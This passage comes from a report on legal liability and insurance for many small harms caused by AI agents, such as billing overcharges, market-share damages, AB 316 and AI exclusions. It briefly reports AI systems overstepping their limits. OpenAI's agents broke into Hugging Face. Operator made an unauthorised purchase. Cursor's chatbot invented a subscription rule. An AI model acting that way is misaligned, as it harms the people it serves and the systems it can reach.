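An automatic refund avoids most of this cost, because the company already has an account for every customer and can credit the next bill. The 18 British energy suppliers that Ofgem investigated repaid customers without a court case. Their refunds and compensation totalled £10.4 million, more than the original overcharge.

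If the wrong invoices share no pattern that engineers can search for, the company could use the judge model described earlier, which catches 80% of the overcharges and wrongly flags 1% of correct invoices. It would flag about 1.31 million invoices in the year. Checking each one by hand for two minutes would cost $1.57 million. Crediting $1.20 on every flagged invoice would cost the same, and the money would go to customers instead of reviewers, though $709,000 of it would go to customers who had been charged correctly.

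The company could also divide the total equally among all its customers. The table compares these options, leaving out lawyers' fees and the cost of changing the software.

| Remedy | The company pays | Overcharged customers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement fund with costs of $2 a head | $1,080,000 | Nothing |
| Credit on each wrong invoice | $1,080,000 | $1,080,000 |
| Credit on each invoice the judge flags | $1,573,000 | $864,000 |
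| 21.6 cents to every customer | $1,080,000 | $179,000 |
| Surrender of the gain | About $1,074,000 | Nothing |
| Public penalty | Whatever the court sets | Nothing |

The company's gain is slightly less than its customers' loss because a few customers complain, and the company spends money on refunds and staff time. Making the company surrender its gain to the state costs little to administer, since nobody has to identify any victims, and it removes the company's advantage over more careful competitors. But a company that must surrender only its gain, and only when caught, still profits on average from carelessness. A penalty can exceed the gain, but it punishes an honest company unless the amount reflects how the error happened and what the company did about it.

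For this company, a credit on each wrong invoice is clearly best if its records allow it. Otherwise, I expect a regulator to prefer credits on flagged invoices because they return four-fifths of the loss, though the company could fairly object to paying one and a half times what it took. An equal credit for everyone is a reasonable compromise when the same customers stay for years and the errors fall at random, but a poor one if the faulty discount was meant for low-income households, because most of the money owed to them would go to people who had lost nothing.

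### Lawsuits over AI agents

By early December 2026, no court appears to have certified a class over small harms from an AI agent's own mistakes. The closest cases concern practices that companies allegedly chose. *Allstate Sued Over AI-Voice Insurance Sales Calls* (Levine, 2026) summarises two proposed class actions filed in November by people who had received sales calls for Allstate insurance. The plaintiffs allege that the calls used artificial or prerecorded voices without consent. The federal law on such calls sets damages of $500 per call, so a few seconds of annoyance can support a substantial claim without anyone having to estimate what the annoyance was worth.

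Other recent claims follow a similar pattern. A proposed class action described in Law360's *Pega's Hidden AI Tool Listens To US Bank Calls, Suit Says* relies on state wiretapping laws, several of which also set fixed damages. Levine (2026), in *DraftKings AI Lawsuit Over Targeted Gambling Promotions*, describes another that accuses the gambling company DraftKings of using a machine-learning model to aim promotions at customers likely to lose more. That model was not an agent in the sense used here.

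*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) collects several cases of small losses caused by AI systems. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission, about the same sum that the Concepcions fought over. Two months later a customer service chatbot for the coding tool Cursor invented a rule that limited each subscription to one device, and many users cancelled before the company apologised and issued refunds. A man misled by Air Canada's chatbot about a discount won his case in 2024, but he had several hundred dollars at stake and could use a cheap online tribunal. Haykel also considers no-fault compensation, which would pay victims without asking who was to blame. Customers would not have to sue, but the scheme would still have to find and pay the people who had lost $1.30.

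The lawsuits over an agent's own conduct concern the break-in at Hugging Face, and they don't depend on adding up individual losses. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that the company is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the case is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

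California's suit, filed on 16 November, treats OpenAI's conduct as a public nuisance, a legal category for harm to the community at large. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Those profits could be hard to calculate because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that no customer paid for, whereas the billing agent's gain is almost exactly what its customers lost.

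## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and insurers

OpenAI both built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face. More often, one company develops a model, another deploys it in an agent, and a user tells the agent what to do. When many small harms add up, each party can blame the other two. Each can also argue that most of the harm would have happened without its contribution.

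### Harm that would have happened anyway

Under the *but-for test*, courts usually hold people liable for harm only if it would not have happened without their act. A wrong invoice that cost a customer $1.20 meets this test, because the customer would otherwise still have the money. But suppose 3,000 agents each send a server one request a second, and the server fails at 2,000 requests a second. It would still have failed if any one agent had sent nothing, so no single agent meets the test, although together they caused the failure.

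Courts can sometimes avoid this problem by treating the single decision behind many small actions as the act. Releasing the faulty billing update was one decision, and without it customers would have kept $30,000 a month. A court could likewise treat an instruction to send 500 emails as one act. This works only when one person or company controls the whole series, and in a negligence case the victims must also show that the decision was careless.

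If several parties contribute to a harm that nobody can divide, a court may hold each of them liable for all of it. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal*, a 1952 Texas case, two companies' pipelines leaked salt water into a man's lake and killed his fish. The court let him claim the full loss from either company because he couldn't show which had killed which fish. Many states have since limited this rule, often so that a minor contributor pays only its own share. The American Law Institute's current restatement of injury law also excuses people whose contribution was trivial if the harm would have happened without them, which could excuse every owner of the 3,000 agents.

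### Sindell and the share of risk

A court can also divide the damages. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered the claim of Judith Sindell, who had developed a bladder tumour and blamed DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and a generation later nobody could tell which one had supplied her mother.

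Sindell relied on a 1948 case in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a man and one of them hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the court held both liable for the whole injury unless one could prove that his shot had not caused it. The judges in *Sindell* thought the same rule would be unfair to the five companies in the appeal, because perhaps none of them had made the pills Sindell's mother took. They also rejected her argument that the companies had acted together, because copying one another's tests and marketing did not amount to a common plan.

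Instead, by four votes to three, the court made each company liable for a share of the damages equal to its share of sales of DES for preventing miscarriage. A company could avoid liability by proving that it hadn't made the pills in question. Sindell had to sue companies that together held a "substantial" share of the market. A company with 10% of sales would pay 10% of every victim's damages. Over many lawsuits, that comes to about the same amount as paying in full for the people its own pills had injured.

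The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay even though it most likely had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. This objection is serious in a single lawsuit, but it is weaker when the company's product has harmed thousands of people, because the company almost certainly owes money to some of them.

Market share worked as a measure of risk because every company's pills were equally dangerous, but AI models differ in how often they cause harm. Suppose anonymous agents send strangers 1,000 emails, 600 written by model A and 400 by model B. If 1% of A's emails and 3% of B's contain harmful falsehoods, A produces 6 harmful emails and B produces 12. A's developer would pay 60% of the damages if they were divided by market share, but only a third if they were divided by share of risk. Dividing them by risk is fairer, but it requires error rates for both models on the same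 kind of work, and such figures are scarce.

### Matching the answers to the four patterns

| Pattern | Would the harm have happened without any one action? | Answer that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| One agent repeatedly harms one victim | Most of it | Treat the agent's whole run as the act |
| One agent harms many victims | That victim's loss would not | Treat the faulty system or update as the act that links the claims |
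| Many agents wear down a shared resource | Nearly all of it | Divide the damages by share of risk |
| Small actions reach a tipping point | Usually all of it | Hold large contributors jointly liable |

Division would work well for the earlier example in which 500 people each email the same 500 strangers. At $36 an hour, the minute a stranger loses to each email is worth 60 cents. A sender who paid every stranger 60 cents would pay $300, the value of the time that sender wasted. Under joint liability, one stranger could demand $300 from a single sender for everyone's emails, which seems much too harsh.

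These answers identify who caused the harm, but a court must also find the conduct wrongful. Sending a stranger one polite email is usually lawful. The developers whose agents saved code on GitHub before the August outage were using the service as GitHub invited them to, and only GitHub could add capacity. A court would have little reason to hold any of these developers liable, even one with thousands of agents, unless that developer had ignored a usage limit or a warning.

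### The developer, the deployer and the user

The company that sent the invoice is the obvious party for the billing agent's customers to sue. It promised them a price and charged more, so they don't need to prove that anyone was careless. Suing the model's developer would be harder, because they have no contract with it and American negligence law generally doesn't compensate strangers for purely financial losses.

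The billing company could try to recover the cost from the developer. But refunding the $360,000 that the update added in a year would only return money the company should never have had. Its own loss is the cost of finding and correcting the errors, and its contract with the developer may cap even that claim. The developer would therefore pay very little for a fault it could have fixed for all its customers at once.

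Haykel argues that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and thinks this is often the developer, which controls the model's design and training. To make liability claims easier, he suggests that legislatures could presume a developer liable if an injury resulted from an agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it had complied or, where no standard existed, had kept reasonable safeguards in place. For billing errors, the cheapest solution probably involves both the billing company, which can detect the errors, and the developer, which can repair the model.

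Users can lose their claims if they share the blame. The journalist whose money OpenAI's Operator spent on eggs had logged the agent into his grocery account. If a court blamed him and OpenAI equally, he would recover half the money in 35 states, by Haykel's count of state rules. In ten others he would get nothing, because they bar claims by anyone who is at least 50% at fault. He would also get nothing in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, where being even 1% at fault defeats a claim.

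A user can also cause the harm. The people who asked agents to send 500 promotional emails chose the task and the number. At the billing company, the user is an employee, and the company is responsible for what its employees do at work.

### California's law on the autonomy defence

After Air Canada's chatbot misled a passenger about a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this argument. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill to rule out such arguments, found no case in which a defendant had used one successfully.

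The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which became law in October 2025, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Business groups had worried that courts would read the bill as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text addresses this concern by allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

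Those exceptions leave most arguments about diffuse harm open. The billing company can't blame the agent, but it can still blame the developer's update. The owner of one of the 3,000 agents can still argue that the server would have failed anyway. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that autonomous systems can behave in ways that developers and deployers don't expect, so foreseeability may also be hard to establish.

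The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a broader approach in 2024. They argued that because AI programs have no intentions, courts should judge the programs' behaviour by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people who make and use the programs responsible. This would help where the law normally requires proof of intent.

### Pricing algorithms with no single culprit

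Customers can lose even when every system works as its owner wants. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) gives the example of German petrol stations, where prices rose after pricing algorithms began reacting to one another, although nobody had agreed to raise them. This harm is also diffuse, since an extra 2 cents a litre would add one euro to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

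The evidence comes from a study by the economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, first released in 2020. They had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. A likely explanation is that each algorithm learned that its rival would quickly match a price cut, so there was no point in making one.

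In those two-station markets, the but-for test works because margins rose only when both stations used the software. Finding a wrongful act is harder. Competition law in Europe and America generally prohibits agreements between rivals, but a station may lawfully respond to a price its competitor displays on a sign. Similarly, the companies in *Sindell* avoided joint liability because imitation alone did not prove a common plan.

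Responsibility is easier to assign when rivals share private information through one supplier. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that its software used confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents. The petrol stations may have had no such link. The broader reporting rules that Fernández Ashman and colleagues want would help regulators notice such price rises. Damages require someone who broke a rule, so to stop the price rises a regulator might have to restrict how the algorithms respond to rivals.

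### Multiplying damages

Even a company that has clearly broken a rule may pay for only a fraction of the harm. In 1998 the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that damages should make up for the cases that escape. If only a share *p* of the harm leads to liability, the formula is:

**damages = harm / p**

The billing agent's overcharges total $1.08 million a year. If *p* is 0.1 and the company pays only ordinary damages, it pays $108,000 on average and keeps $972,000. Under the formula, a customer who proves a $1.20 overcharge receives $12. If a tenth of the overcharges lead to such claims, the company pays $1.08 million in all. If instead the company has a one in ten chance of being held liable for everything, the award should be $10.8 million.

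The multiplier is meant to make a company treat other people's losses as its own costs. That works for a factory that pollutes a river and gains nothing from what the fishermen lose, but the billing company receives the money its customers lose. If it misses the faulty update for a year, it gains $360,000 and can expect to pay $360,000 in damages, so it breaks even. Reviewers who would catch the fault within about eight days cost $219,000 a year, so hiring them would leave the company worse off. Damages would have to be about 16 times the loss to make the reviewers worth hiring.

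A court would also have to estimate *p*, although it sees only the cases that reach it. If the true figure is 0.2, a tenfold award is twice what it should be. *p* also depends on the company's behaviour. A company that reports its own errors and repays everyone has a *p* of 1 and should pay no extra, which gives companies a reason to come forward. In a class action that covers every customer, *p* may also be close to 1, and multiplying the damages would then punish the company for losses it had already repaid.

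American law allows such awards mainly as *punitive damages*, which usually require malice, fraud or recklessness, so an honest billing error wouldn't qualify. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times compensatory damages. A *p* of 0.1 gives a ratio of nine to one, just inside that limit, while a *p* of 0.05 gives 19 to one. In 2007 the Court also barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, which comes close to forbidding the multiplier's purpose.

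Judges have, however, allowed large awards for small harms. In *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), Judge Posner upheld punitive damages of $186,000 for each of two motel guests bitten by bedbugs, although their ordinary damages were only $5,000 each. He reasoned that a wrongdoer who escapes half the time should pay twice as much when caught. But the motel's managers had known about the bedbugs and kept renting out the rooms.

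### How an insurer counts small claims

A company may also pass its liability on to an insurer. Most policies have a *deductible*, the part of each claim that the policyholder pays, and a limit on what the insurer pays for any one claim. The amount the insurer pays therefore depends on what counts as one claim, so policies contain *aggregation clauses*, which, like the linking tests in reporting rules, define when several claims count as one.

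The leading British dispute arose after companies in the Lloyds TSB banking group persuaded people to leave their employers' pension schemes without properly comparing the costs and benefits. About 22,000 customers claimed compensation, according to Insurance Post's *Mis-selling claim hit by aggregation failure*. The law firm CMS's *House of Lords overturn Court of Appeal decision on aggregation* puts the total at about £125 million, with no claim above £35,000. The deductible was £1 million per claim, so the insurer owed nothing if each customer's claim was separate. If they all counted as one claim, the companies bore only the first £1 million.

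The insurance policy in *Lloyds TSB v Lloyds Bank* (2003) combined claims resulting from a "single act or omission (or related series of acts or omissions)". The trial judge treated management's failure to train its sales staff as a single omission. The Court of Appeal disagreed but thought the bad sales were similar enough to form a related series. The House of Lords unanimously rejected both arguments. The policy covered breaches of the sales rules, so the relevant acts were the breaches themselves, and the staff had committed a separate breach with each customer.

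Other wording could have produced the opposite result. Devereux Chambers' *Watch your Words* explains that clauses based on an "originating cause" let courts look further back for a common cause, such as poor training. Even then, similar mistakes are not enough to show a common cause if each person made them independently. The case for a common cause is stronger when the mistakes come from thousands of copies of one model than when they come from thousands of salespeople. Under the Lloyds wording, though, each wrong invoice would probably still be a separate act.

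A broad clause doesn't always favour the policyholder. In *AIG Europe Limited v Woodman and others* (2017), investors in two failed holiday developments, in Turkey and Morocco, claimed over £10 million from the solicitors who had released their money. The insurer's limit was £3 million per claim, so the insurer wanted to combine the claims. The UK Supreme Court held that the claims within each development should be combined, but that on the facts before it the two developments were separate, despite their "striking similarity".

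The billing agent shows both effects. Insurers would rarely cover refunds of money that a company should never have had, but suppose this one does, and pays at most $500,000 for any one claim:

| What counts as one claim | Insurer pays with a $100,000 deductible | Insurer pays with no deductible |
|---|---|---|
| Each wrong invoice | $0 | $1,080,000 |
| All errors from the update, with older errors counted separately | $260,000 | $1,080,000 |
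| All errors from the billing system | $500,000 | $500,000 |

### Insurers' retreat from AI losses

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they often covered losses from it by default. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) lists three of them. The broadest stops general liability policies from covering bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. A lawyer told Jergler in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, but that it was too early to know how many would. These exclusions wouldn't affect the billing company much, because an overcharge isn't one of those kinds of harm.

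The insurer W. R. Berkley has considered excluding claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*. Such wording in a professional liability policy could leave the billing company without cover. AIG sought permission for exclusions but told regulators it had no plans to use them yet. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

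Insurers mainly fear many losses at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a badly calibrated vision system that approves a factory's entire defective production run, which turns one error into thousands of identical claims. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims.

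Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total loss is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the companies use one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Its average annual cost is still $10 million, but it must have $1 billion available.

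Cyber insurers have been less eager to withdraw. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that most were clarifying how their policies apply to AI, although some were discussing exclusions for cases where one model fails at many companies. A policy written for break-ins may not cover a loss caused by an agent using access its owner gave it. A few insurers, including Munich Re and Armilla AI, sell separate cover for models that perform badly or invent facts.

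Insurers that stay in the market could notice faults that no single company can see, because they receive claims from many companies that use the same model. But a company has little reason to report a loss smaller than its deductible, so an insurer that treats every wrong invoice as a separate claim may never hear about the errors.
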